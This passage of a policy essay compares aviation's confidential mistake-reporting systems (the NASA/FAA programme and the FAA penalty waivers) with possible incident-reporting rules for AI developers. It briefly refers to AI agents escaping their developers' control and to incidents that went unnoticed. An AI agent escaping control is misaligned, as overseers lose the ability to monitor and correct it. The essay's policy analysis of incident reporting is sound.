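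Aviation offers a way to make it less risky for people to report mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting such mistakes. NASA removes the names from reports before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

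That system mainly protects individuals, so a closer model for AI developers is the FAA's separate programme for airlines and manufacturers. A company can avoid a fine if it reports an accidental violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could avoid a fine by promptly reporting an escaped agent, but not after making a false launch claim or hiding an incident. A government could therefore combine the rule with heavy penalties for deception. In the example above, if protection cut the cost of reporting from $10 million to less than $2.2 million, honesty would be the cheaper choice even with a penalty of only $1 million.

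The comparison with aviation is limited because radar and flight recorders often reveal errors that pilots might prefer to hide, whereas a developer may have the only records of an escape. No protection would have led OpenAI and Anthropic to report incidents they had failed to notice.

American AI rules so far give developers who report incidents only some of the protections that aviation gives pilots. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but it does not promise to waive penalties for a developer that reports its own violation. In October a White House task force announced that developers must immediately notify the government of incidents. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The FAA, by contrast, had NASA collect pilots' reports because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency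 that could suspend their licences.
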